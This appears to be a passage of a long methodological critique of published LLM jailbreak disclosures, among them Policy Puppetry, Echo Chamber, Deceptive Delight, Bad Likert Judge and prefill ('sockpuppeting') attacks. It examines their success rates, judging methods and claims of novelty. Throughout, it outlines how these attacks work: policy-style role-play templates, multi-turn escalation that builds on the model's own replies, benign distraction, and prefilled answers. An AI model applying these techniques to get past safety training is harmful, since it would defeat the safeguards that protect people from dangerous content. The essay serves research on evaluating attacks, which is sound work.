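News headlines omitted qualifications that appeared in the articles. Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) says "nearly every major LLM" in the text. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* mentions "minor adjustments in some cases" near the end, and reports HiddenLayer's results without independent testing.

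### What a "Yes" can establish

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, defines an experiment by its model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge. HiddenLayer gives the model and the attack. It doesn't say whether content filters were on, which requests it tried on which model, how often it tried them, or how it decided that a response was harmful. It also doesn't report a baseline.

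A "Yes" presumably means that HiddenLayer got at least one response it considered harmful. As with Microsoft's list for Skeleton Key, one such response is enough to show that a model can be jailbroken. The post shows examples from seven of the 21 models.

But a "Yes" doesn't show how often the technique works, and it seems to have failed sometimes. McCauley and colleagues mention a variation that gives "more consistent results" for some requests, so the results without it must have been less consistent. They also say that a shortened prompt keeps "similar levels of effectiveness", but never give the levels.

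The number of attempts makes an enormous difference here. Suppose that the unmodified prompt has the same chance p of success on each of the 18 models, and that attempts are independent. If HiddenLayer tried once per model, 18 successes in a row would point to a success rate above about 85%, by the same reasoning as for Skeleton Key. If it tried up to ten times per model and stopped at the first success, the chance of 18 successes is

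[1 − (1 − p)^10]^18,

which falls to 5% only at p ≈ 0.17. The same 18 entries could therefore come from a technique that nearly always works or from one that usually fails.

In other tests, techniques that worked on a model still failed in most attempts. Kien Do of TrendAI Research, part of the security firm Trend Micro, tested a different technique on 11 models. It was blocked before it could reach three of them, and all the others were "at least partially vulnerable". Each of those would have been a "Yes" in a table like HiddenLayer's, but the highest success rate was 15.7%. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that another technique succeeded in 14.9% of attempts on GPT-4.1 and 14.3% on GPT-4o, both of which have a plain "Yes" in HiddenLayer's table. All five harmful requests in that test still worked at least once on both models.

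The missing baseline and judging rule make it even harder to tell how much the technique contributed. When Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests 100 times each without any jailbreak, every request succeeded at least once according to a keyword search, and half did according to a stricter judge model. They used open models, and the commercial ones on HiddenLayer's list would presumably have been more resistant. Still, a tester who repeats requests often enough and judges the answers leniently can record a "Yes" for every model without using a jailbreak.

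One remedy is to require the same prompt to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) finds that success rates can drop sharply when a prompt must succeed ten times instead of once, because some prompts had passed only by chance. HiddenLayer could have run this check on its 18 unadjusted entries by sending 180 messages, ten for each.

### Universal and transferable

HiddenLayer claims that Policy Puppetry is both universal and transferable, and the two claims need different tests. McCauley and colleagues call a technique universal if it can extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and transferable if it can extract particular harmful content from any model. These definitions are stricter than the usual ones, which require only that a technique work for many kinds of request or on many models.

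They also write that earlier bypasses were not universal. Three months before, *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper on filters to stop universal jailbreaks, had already described "many prevalent universal jailbreak strategies".

Testers can check whether a technique is universal by keeping the model and the template fixed and varying the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's demanding version of this test, in which participants look for one strategy that works on eight harmful questions. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards, and Anthropic treats a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests universal jailbreaks on questions that the attacker did not use while developing them,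 which guards against techniques that work only on the examples used to develop them.

Eight questions are too few to support "practically any". If that phrase means at least 95% of forbidden requests, a tester would need about 59 randomly chosen requests, all of them successful, because a bypass that worked 95% of the time would succeed on all 59 with a probability of just under 5% (0.95^59). The requests would also have to cover the different kinds of forbidden request, not only one kind, such as insults.

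A transferability test keeps the whole prompt fixed and varies the model. *PsychJail* (2026) does this with conversations, replaying those that worked on one model, unchanged, on the others. HiddenLayer's 18 plain entries amount to such a test, though the number of attempts is unknown. The unmodified prompt evidently failed on the other three models, or did not work often enough.

HiddenLayer claims both properties, so it would have to test many requests on each model to support that claim. Its table has one entry per model and no breakdown by request. McCauley and colleagues name four areas in which the technique worked: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; mass violence; self-harm; and system prompt leaks. They concede that it doesn't extract system prompts from more advanced reasoning models. They don't say whether they compared the leaked text with any model's real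 instructions.

A proper test was affordable. Forty requests, tried five times each on 21 models, would have taken

40 × 5 × 21 = 4,200

attempts, about half as many as Unit 42 had run for Deceptive Delight.

HiddenLayer's evidence for transferability is fairly good, because it lists models from eight companies and anyone could try the published template on them. The evidence for universality is weaker, consisting of a handful of examples and the company's own assertion.

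### Were the answers accurate?

HiddenLayer doesn't report checking whether the answers were correct. This doesn't undermine McCauley and colleagues' claim that the outputs are "in clear violation of AI safety policies", since a wrong answer can still violate a policy. But they also warn that anyone with a keyboard can now get help with mass-casualty weapons, which is true only if the help works.

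For the same reason, researchers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe a range of definitions in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The broadest counts any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is wrong. This suits tests of safety training, as well as requests that a model should refuse whatever the quality of its answer, such as requests for threats against a real person. The strictest counts only correct and sufficiently complete instructions, which suits estimates of the danger.

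The choice of judging method can change a result considerably. Wu and colleagues collected 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step of an answer against sources on the web, still passed 42%. They also applied it to multi-step responses from four public collections that earlier researchers had labelled as successes. It rejected 51% in one, 35% in another, 22% in a third and none in the fourth. Those verdicts also come from a language model, and nobody independently settled the disagreements.

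A harmful answer can also fail to address the request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives the example of a request about physical assault that produced a text about online assault. Earlier judging methods counted this as a success, but the paper counts it as a failure.

Jailbreaks can themselves make answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) without having to check weapons instructions. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, depending on the jailbreak.

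This is less reassuring with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using harmless biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks based on role-play and similar devices, the group that Policy Puppetry most resembles, reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model above Haiku 4.5. The models on HiddenLayer's list are older than any in that study, so their answers may have degraded more.

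The answers obtained with Policy Puppetry were therefore probably worse than what the same models could have written if no jailbreak had been needed, but they were not necessarily useless. A specialist's review of even twenty of these answers would have been more informative than a few more rows marked "Yes".

### The template on other models

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of HiddenLayer's 21 entries. The best outside evidence comes from *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which tested the published template on other models to compare it with its own attacks.

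Two of these were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open models that OpenAI released a few months after HiddenLayer's post. On requests from HarmBench, the template succeeded 28.5% of the time on the smaller model and 28.9% on the larger. On three other sets of requests (AdvBench, CatQA and JBB-Behaviors) the rates ranged from 1.8% to 10.9%. Direct requests almost never worked, so the template did have an effect, but a small one for a supposedly universal bypass. (Chen and colleagues write in their text that its success rates were below 10%, which their own HarmBench results contradict.)

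The rate on HarmBench was about ten times the rate on AdvBench, but a tester using either benchmark alone could have put "Yes" in a table.

The template did better on three other open reasoning models than on the two gpt-oss models, which scored about 12% or less on the four sets. Chen and colleagues give figures of 16–24% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22–33% for a small Qwen model and 38–41% for the smaller of DeepSeek's two Llama-based distilled models. Going by the caption, these figures are probably all average harm scores, not success rates. Chen and colleagues show no baseline beside the figures for the three other models, and the larger distilled Llama model had answered most plain requests for help with cyberattacks in Zhou and colleagues' test.

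Chen and colleagues used the published template without adapting it to each model, and it largely failed on gpt-oss. This is a fair test of the "point-and-shoot" claim, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with the same idea. McCauley and colleagues had said that advanced reasoning models needed adjustments, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival attack they are comparing with their own.

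HiddenLayer had predicted that the weakness would be "difficult to patch" because it came from the way developers train models on instructions and policies. The company recommended additional security tools, including its own. The general weakness may well be hard to remove, but a published template is easy to block. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reported a 0% success rate for an old and famous persona trick on customised versions of ChatGPT. According to the study, the most likely reason is that OpenAI had included well-known jailbreak prompts in later training.

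Fixed templates now do badly against the best-defended models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of them almost never succeeded on either model, while attacks that searched for a new wording after each refusal succeeded about 5–9% of the time. The study doesn't name Policy Puppetry, but HiddenLayer's template is also a fixed text that doesn't respond to refusals. A published template can keep working much longer on less well-defended models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

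## Echo Chamber: NeuralTrust's announcement of June 2025 and its later paper

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona firm founded in 2024, announced in June 2025 that its Echo Chamber jailbreak worked more than 90% of the time in half of the categories tested. In January 2026 its researchers published a paper on the same jailbreak that reported an average success rate of 45%.

Echo Chamber is a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless-looking hints and leads the model to build on them in its own answers, so the attacker never has to state the goal. Ahmad Alobaid, the NeuralTrust researcher who discovered it, says in The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs* (2025) that the attacker in Microsoft's Crescendo steers the conversation from the start, while in Echo Chamber the attacker first lets the model fill in gaps and then steers it with its own responses.

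### The announcement

The announcement, NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025), gives results for eight categories adapted from the Crescendo paper:

| Categories | ASR |
|---|---|
| Sexism, violence, hate speech, pornography | Above 90% |
| Misinformation, self-harm | About 80% |
| Profanity, illegal activity | Above 40% |

NeuralTrust gives no overall average, but if every category had the same number of attempts, the average must have been at least roughly

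(4 × 90 + 2 × 80 + 2 × 40) / 8 = 75%.

It is unclear how many attempts these figures cover. The summary of the post names five models, while the description of the test mentions "two leading LLMs". Three of the five are OpenAI's (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano) and two are Google's (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so perhaps the writer meant the models of two companies. NeuralTrust also reports 200 attempts per model, made up of eight categories, two opening texts and ten attempts with each. That makes

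8 × 2 × 10 = 160.

Ten categories would make exactly 200, so NeuralTrust may have left two categories out of the post, or someone may have miscounted. The whole test had between 320 and 1,000 attempts, depending on which numbers are right. Every attempt in a category began from one of the same two texts, so many of the attempts were close to repeats.

NeuralTrust counted an attempt as a success if the model produced "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" without a refusal or safety warning. It doesn't say whether a person or a judge model decided this. It says ambiguous or incomplete answers caused occasional false positives, which it calls limited, but it gives no number. It also reports no baseline, apart from one example of a direct request that a model refused.

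The categories with the highest success rates may not have been the most dangerous. NeuralTrust doesn't list its requests, but the ones Russinovich and colleagues used for Crescendo were often mild. Their only violence task was a story in which one man cuts another in a fight, and their pornography tasks were fictional sex scenes. For illegal activities, they requested instructions for making an incendiary weapon, a drug and a toxin. If NeuralTrust used similar requests, Echo Chamber was much better at getting models to write unpleasant fiction than dangerous instructions. Profanity is the exception, because it is mild but had one of the lowest rates.

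NeuralTrust contradicts itself in explaining why success rates varied by category. It describes the four categories above 90% as among "the most tightly guarded", but attributes the lower rates for profanity and illegal activity to stricter enforcement there.

The press release was less careful than the post. In its press release, three days after the announcement, NeuralTrust (2025) claimed a success rate above 90% in categories "such as violence, hate speech, and illegal instructions", but the post gives only "above 40%" for illegal activity.

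News reports mostly followed NeuralTrust's post. SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* gives 200 attempts on each of the five models, which removes one contradiction without explaining it. For misinformation and self-harm, The Hacker News changed "approximately 80%" to "nearly 80%", and SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* changed it to more than 80%. SC Media asked NeuralTrust whether the technique worked for phishing or malware, but got no reply.

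### The paper

The later paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), is much easier to check than the announcement. It names the seven models tested, lists the 12 tasks, compares the technique with two others and publishes the code. The tasks come from AdvBench, three each on violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation. All seven models refused all 12 tasks when asked directly.

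Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of runs, Crescendo in 28.6% and DAN in 9.5%. DAN, short for "Do anything now", is the old single-message persona trick that Unit 42 had also tried on web products.

The paper gives percentages, but they fit only one set of counts, which suggests that the researchers ran each technique once per task and model:

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
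| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **Total** | **36 of 80** | **24 of 84** | **8 of 84** |

Four Echo Chamber runs are missing, and Alobaid and colleagues don't explain why. They mention that the model writing the attacks sometimes refused, which may be the reason. Counting the four runs as failures would lower the success rate only slightly, to 42.9%.

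Echo Chamber may well be a better technique than Crescendo, but 12 tasks are too few to establish it. More than a third of its lead comes from one weapon-design task, on which Echo Chamber succeeded with all seven models and Crescendo with one. Without that task, Echo Chamber's success rate is about 40% and Crescendo's about 30%. If the 12 tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks, as in the calculation for Deceptive Delight, the average lead is about 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least ±20. Crescendo did better on fraud, at 66.7% to 50.0%, and at least as well on the two GPT-5 models.

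Crescendo also did far worse in NeuralTrust's test than in Microsoft's AdvBench test, where it averaged 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. The newer models and the choice of especially harmful tasks could explain this. NeuralTrust's version of the attack may also have been weaker, and the paper doesn't give the maximum number of turns for either technique.

DAN is a weak baseline for a new technique. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online and found five that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts the researchers tested had success rates below 10%. In NeuralTrust's test, all eight of DAN's successes were on Google's models.

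The category results also partly answer SC Media's question about malware. Echo Chamber succeeded in half of the hacking runs, including six of the seven on breaking into a company's network, but in none of the seven on writing a virus.

#### Two judges

Alobaid and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the responses in two stages. The first checked whether the final response achieved the task. The second compared the response with descriptions of a success and a failure written for that task. The researchers also read the responses to the most successful prompts.

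NeuralTrust used a second judge to remove false successes, which should lower the reported success rate. The second judge in the Crescendo study mainly recovered missed successes instead. NeuralTrust's paper doesn't give the number of verdicts its second judge changed or the rate at which the judges agreed with a person.

The descriptions could still be lenient. In the paper's example, a response about an incendiary weapon counts as a success if it contains the ingredients or the instructions, so a bare list of ingredients could pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the attacks and was one of the seven targets. Echo Chamber succeeded against it in 5 of 11 runs, almost exactly the average, so there is no obvious sign that its three roles distorted its own result.

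#### The test by hand

In a separate test, the researchers carried out the attack by hand on DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. They tried to get each model to write a racist manifesto, an article against vaccines and instructions for an incendiary weapon. They succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Moderation stopped them from getting the weapon instructions from GPT-4.1.

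That is 93%, but they allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, and usually edited and resubmitted a message when the model refused it. An attack that works 45% of the time, with independent attempts, would succeed at least once in four with probability

1 − (1 − 0.45)^4 ≈ 91%.

The 93% and 45% figures could therefore reflect different ways of counting results for an equally effective attack. The tasks also differed, and two of the three were to write opinionated articles rather than instructions.

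### From 75% to 45%

This way of counting doesn't explain the gap between the announcement and the paper, because NeuralTrust apparently counted every attempt separately in June. The two tests differ in at least four other ways.

Some of the paper's models were newer. Without GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Echo Chamber's rate in the paper rises to 32 of 57, or 56%, so those two models could account for about 11 of the 30 points. Other evidence also suggests that newer models resist older attacks better. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) reports that earlier multi-turn attacks almost entirely failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though that comparison was meant to show that a new attack did better. Some multi-turn attacks still work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco got biological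 weapon information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

The tasks probably matter more. Echo Chamber's success rate for misinformation was about 80% in the announcement and 25% in the paper, but the two categories may share only a name. The Crescendo tasks that NeuralTrust adapted in June included a blog post calling climate change a hoax, while the paper's misinformation tasks included fake news meant to cause panic or racial hatred. The results for crime are much closer. The announcement gives above 40% for illegal activity, and the paper gives 50% for both hacking and fraud.

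The attacker may also have changed. In June a NeuralTrust expert guided the example conversation, and the firm then added the attack to its catalogue and used it for the measurements. The post doesn't make clear whether a person or a program wrote the messages for those measurements. In the paper's main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacker's messages. A program may steer a conversation less skilfully than an expert, and it may refuse to attack at all. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of multi-turn attacks, lost three of ten possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro because the attacking model refused. Counting such turns as failed attacks makes the target look safer than it is.

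Finally, the judges were different, and the paper's procedure was probably stricter. But a lenient judge can't easily explain the whole gap by itself. If the true rate in June had been 45% and the judge had caught every real success, it would have had to pass

(0.75 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 55%

of the failures to produce an average of 75%. That is a lot for false positives that NeuralTrust called limited.

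The published data don't show how much each cause contributed to the gap, because they all changed at once. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both tests. Its rate in the paper, 73%, is close to the June average for all models, but NeuralTrust didn't publish a June figure for that model alone. The 73% also comes from only 11 runs, eight of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Alobaid and colleagues don't mention the June rates or explain why theirs are lower.

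NeuralTrust could run the missing experiment simply by sending its June requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash again, using the paper's program and judges, and then changing one thing at a time. Outsiders have the program but not the June requests.

### Grok-4 and GPT-5

Between the announcement and the paper, NeuralTrust also used Echo Chamber on two newly released models, each time combining it with something else.

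xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July 2025, and NeuralTrust announced a jailbreak two days later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, the first prompts were too direct and set off the model's safeguards. Subtler ones made progress, but SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* quotes NeuralTrust as writing that Echo Chamber "wasn't sufficient on its own". The researchers added Crescendo and got the response they wanted after two more turns.

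NeuralTrust then tested the combination of Echo Chamber and Crescendo by hand on the three illegal activities from the Crescendo paper. It succeeded 67% of the time for the incendiary weapon, 50% for the drug and 30% for the toxin. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, gives the same rates but not the number of attempts. The 67% could be two successes in three attempts and the 50% one in two, although 30% requires at least ten attempts. It is also unclear how much Echo Chamber contributed, because NeuralTrust didn't publish rates for either technique alone. In one trial, the model produced the harmful content without Crescendo.

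On 8 August 2025, Jordà (2025) reported in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* a jailbreak of gpt-5-chat that combined Echo Chamber with a fictional story. Jordà tried only one objective, again the incendiary weapon, and recorded one "successful instance observed". Jordà describes the results as qualitative and gives neither a success rate nor the number of failures, so the result, like a "Yes" in HiddenLayer's table, doesn't show how often the attack works. The later Echo Chamber paper found success rates below 20% on the two smaller GPT-5 models and didn't include gpt-5-chat.

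NeuralTrust updated its Grok-4 post in October 2026, and some of its claims are now stronger. In 2025, the firm wrote, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that the added Crescendo step "typically succeeds within two iterations", after which the model either complied or refused. Pignati now writes that the combination succeeded within two turns in every case where Echo Chamber had "established a foothold". This claim is hard to test, because anyone can explain a failed attack by saying it never had a foothold. The post also compares Grok-4's success rates of 30–67% with 10% for a "hardened" GPT-4o, although Grok-4 ran without any system prompt. For Echo Chamber itself, Pignati still cites success rates above 90% on violence and hate speech, and doesn't mention the 45% that NeuralTrust's own researchers had published nine months earlier.

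## Whether the techniques were new

A named disclosure may present any of four achievements as a discovery. A researcher may find a weakness that nobody had described, combine known tricks in a new way, get a known result with fewer messages or less skill, or test a known technique on models where nobody had tried it.

Different kinds of novelty call for different responses. A new weakness may make existing defences useless, so developers need to hear about it quickly. A new combination of known techniques can get past a filter that recognises only the separate parts, and a version that needs fewer resources lets more people use an attack. A new measurement does not change how dangerous the attack is, but customers can use it to see whether their model still has an old problem.

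Claims to have found a new weakness are the hardest to judge, because they depend on how broadly one describes the weakness. In 2023 Wei and colleagues traced the jailbreaks that ChatGPT users had found to two causes. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) summarises them: either a model's abilities conflict with its safety goals, or its safety training doesn't cover something the model can do. All the named techniques fit at least one of these descriptions, but almost any imaginable jailbreak would too, so by this standard nothing since 2023 has been new. It is more useful to ask whether an earlier technique used the same trick.

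### Crescendo and Echo Chamber

Multi-turn attacks existed before Crescendo. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several others, including one from a 2023 study that used a conversation to extract personal information. It describes Crescendo as using the model's own answers to steer a harmless-looking conversation, which makes it a new variant of a known type of attack. Crescendo's measurements are a stronger contribution than the technique, because Russinovich and colleagues ran it and four other attacks on the same requests.

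Alobaid and colleagues list seven predecessors of Echo Chamber in a table: Chain of Utterances (2023); PAIR, Chain of Attack and the Context Fusion Attack (2024); and Red Queen, Foot in the Door and Crescendo (2025). According to the caption, the attacks are ordered by the date of their first preprints, but Crescendo is out of place. Its preprint appeared in April 2024, and Sun and colleagues cited it that August in the paper that introduced the Context Fusion Attack. The table gives 2025, the year of Crescendo's conference publication. This is probably an innocent mistake, but it makes Crescendo look like a contemporary of Echo Chamber when it is more than a year older.

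Alobaid and colleagues acknowledge that Echo Chamber borrows from earlier techniques. They say its gradual escalation resembles Foot in the Door, and that it chooses which of the model's answers to pursue in a similar way to Chain of Attack. They still claim a "distinct niche" for it, arguing that it exploits the model's "consistency bias", its tendency to stick to what it has already written. But in the same section they write that Foot in the Door exploits this bias too, and Crescendo also builds on the model's earlier answers.

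The remaining part of Echo Chamber is its opening, in which the attacker plants hints and leaves the model to fill in the gaps. The technique is therefore a new combination. NeuralTrust's comparison with Crescendo on newer models was also new, though small.

### Deceptive Delight

Unit 42 compares Deceptive Delight with two earlier attacks, Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack. The Context Fusion Attack removes the most alarming words from a harmful request, builds a harmless conversation around the subject, and then brings the request back in milder terms. It appeared in an academic paper, but four of the paper's five authors worked at 360 AI Security Lab, so it also came largely from the security industry. Deceptive Delight also uses harmless material as cover, but draws it from pleasant topics unrelated to the harmful one.

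The attacks most similar to Deceptive Delight use a single message, and Unit 42 leaves them out of its discussion of related work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, hid requests in stories within stories. Wang, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Hidden You Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*, broke a harmful aim into innocent-looking statements and scattered them through a truthful article.

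In August 2024 a larger team that included the same three researchers placed the whole request inside a harmless article. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*, report an average success rate of 63% on four models. That is close to Unit 42's 65%, but the two tests used different requests, so the similarity means little. Like Unit 42, they argue that the harmless text draws the model's attention away from the request, but this argument appears in a February 2025 revision, so it may be later than Unit 42's.

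Another team had definitely proposed distraction before Unit 42, and had tested it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, published in March 2024, seven months before Deceptive Delight. Their attack hides a request in a complicated, unrelated scenario, then draws the model's answer back to the request. They removed each of these parts in turn and measured the best attack that an automated search could still find. Converted from their percentages into counts out of 50 requests, the results are:

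| Version of the attack | Successes on Llama 2 | Successes on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17 | 17 |
| Without hiding the request | 1 | 17 |
| Without drawing the answer back | 18 | 4 |

Hiding the request was essential on Llama 2 but made no difference on ChatGPT. Each number apparently comes from a single search, so the difference between 17 and 18 is meaningless, but a fall from 17 to 1 is too large to be chance. Unit 42 applied its "attention span" explanation to language models in general, but on this evidence the explanation could be right for some of the eight models Unit 42 tested and wrong for others.

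Unit 42's case for novelty is that Deceptive Delight is "much simpler" than other multi-turn techniques and needs far fewer turns. This is a claim to a cheaper version, and against Crescendo it is plausible. One rough measure of cost is the number of messages an attacker sends for each success:

messages per success = messages per attempt / success rate.

Deceptive Delight uses three messages per attempt, so it needs an average of 3 / 0.646 ≈ 4.6 messages per success. A Crescendo attempt in Microsoft's test could take up to ten rounds, so the average on GPT-4 was at most 10 / 0.562 ≈ 18, not counting messages that the program withdrew after refusals. Crescendo also needs a person or another model to adapt each message to the last reply, so Deceptive Delight probably takes less skill.

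These two figures come from different models and requests, though. Unit 42 has not published a side-by-side test of the two techniques, not even in its study of 17 web products.

The claim that Deceptive Delight is shorter does not hold against single-message attacks. The best template that Xiao and colleagues found worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4 with one message each, or about 2.6 messages per success. Unit 42 could reply that Xiao and colleagues' search for a template could use up to 2,500 trial messages, while Deceptive Delight needs no search. Skipping the search is an advantage for an attacker who wants only one or two answers.

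Deceptive Delight combines a known way of disguising harmful requests with a short conversation. The combination is new, but it did not expose a new weakness. The technique probably takes less effort than Crescendo, and it was tested on a much larger scale than its predecessors.

### Bad Likert Judge

Bad Likert Judge has the strongest claim to being new, because it uses the model's ability to grade harmful content. The most similar technique is the Analysis-Based Jailbreak, which the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) lists among manual jailbreaks. As its name suggests, that attack relies on an analysis task, and grading is a kind of analysis. But the survey came out in May 2025, some months after Unit 42's post, so the listing doesn't prove that the Analysis-Based Jailbreak came first.

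The more general trick of wrapping a forbidden request in another task is older. In March 2024, Xiao and colleagues mentioned earlier work that did this, and they chose distraction partly to avoid writing such tasks by hand.

Whether Bad Likert Judge goes beyond this depends on why it works. If the grading itself matters, as Unit 42 argues, then Unit 42 may have found a new weakness. If the grading is only a pretext, the technique is a variation on an old one. Unit 42 ran no test that could separate the two explanations, so it is unclear why the technique works or whether it is new.

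Unit 42's measurements were new in either case, especially the second run with filters on.

### Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry

People had been trying to get chatbots to break their rules since 2022, when a Reddit user introduced the DAN persona. Wang, Wang and colleagues mention two similar personas, STAN ("Strive to Avoid Norms") and AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"). All three rely on the model playing a character that ignores the rules.

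Skeleton Key requires a smaller change than DAN-style prompts do, because the model keeps its own identity and most of its rules and only agrees to amend them. A small change to a familiar trick can matter when developers have trained their models against the familiar version. Most DAN-style prompts had stopped working well on ChatGPT by the end of 2023, but Skeleton Key worked on models from six developers the following spring. Microsoft had found a gap in the defences against a known weakness, and that was worth reporting.

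Policy Puppetry, HiddenLayer's technique of April 2025, has a closer predecessor. A year earlier, Andriushchenko and colleagues had published a template built around a structured list of rules for the model to follow. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on all 50 of their test requests. HiddenLayer's version combines two existing methods, structured rules, which it formats like a configuration file, and role-play, which HiddenLayer itself calls well-known.

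HiddenLayer's stronger claim is that its technique works across many models. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to change their template for some models and add other methods for others, and they concluded that no single method works on all of them. One unchanged prompt that worked reliably on 18 models would be a new and important result, but HiddenLayer's column of "Yes" entries doesn't show that its prompt worked reliably.

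HiddenLayer's statement that earlier bypasses were not universal is wrong in the ordinary sense of "universal". Zou and colleagues used "universal and transferable" in the title of a 2023 jailbreak paper, and Xiao and colleagues designed their templates to work with any harmful request.

### The prefill attack, 2023 to 2026

TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, which the security firm Trend Micro published in April 2026, describes a jailbreak that researchers had studied under other names for more than two years. Most researchers call it a prefill attack. Some services let the user write the beginning of the model's answer, and if that beginning agrees to the request, the model tends to continue from it.

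Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues at the University of Illinois and the software company VMware described it in December 2023 in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They tested 485 harmful requests on a small Llama 2 model, and one of the researchers judged 90.9% of the answers harmful with the attack and 0.4% without it. Llama Guard, an automated classifier, flagged only 66.2% of the answers with the attack because it missed many harmful ones. The researchers added that some successful attacks produced only vague or possibly wrong answers.

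Even in this paper, Vega and colleagues used the simplest form of the attack only as a baseline for their own, more elaborate form. They also identified the obvious defence, which is to stop a service's users from writing any part of the model's answer.

Four months later Andriushchenko and colleagues applied the method to commercial models, citing Vega and colleagues. They combined it with their template, and the revised version of their paper reports success on all 50 requests for each of five Claude models, although the judge model made several mistakes on one of them. By December 2024 researchers were studying defences. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, could refuse every attempt with two popular older attacks but were still extremely vulnerable to prefilling.

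In April 2025, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) subtitled their paper *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* "A Novel Approach" and described it as, to their knowledge, the first systematic investigation of the attack. Their reference list includes none of the three earlier papers. They tested a fixed version of the attack and a version that another model improved step by step. The second version succeeded more than 99% of the time on DeepSeek V3.

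On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two versions succeeded on 12% and 23% of requests, as scored by a judge model. The revised paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues reports 100% on a model of that name. Li, Hu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it doesn't prove that the newer attack was worse, because the requests, the number of tries and probably the exact model version differed.

Li, Hu and colleagues contributed a new measurement, though they presented it as a new weakness. They ran two controls, each of which removed one ingredient of the attack. Neither control succeeded more than 8% of the time on any of the six models, while the fixed version reached 57% on DeepSeek V3 and 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is good evidence about why the attack works. Unit 42 ran no controls of this kind for either of its techniques.

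The word "sockpuppetting" dates from January 2026. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) initially used it for the plain prefill attack, and their original subtitle described jailbreaks "Without Optimization". They cited Andriushchenko and colleagues but not Vega and colleagues.

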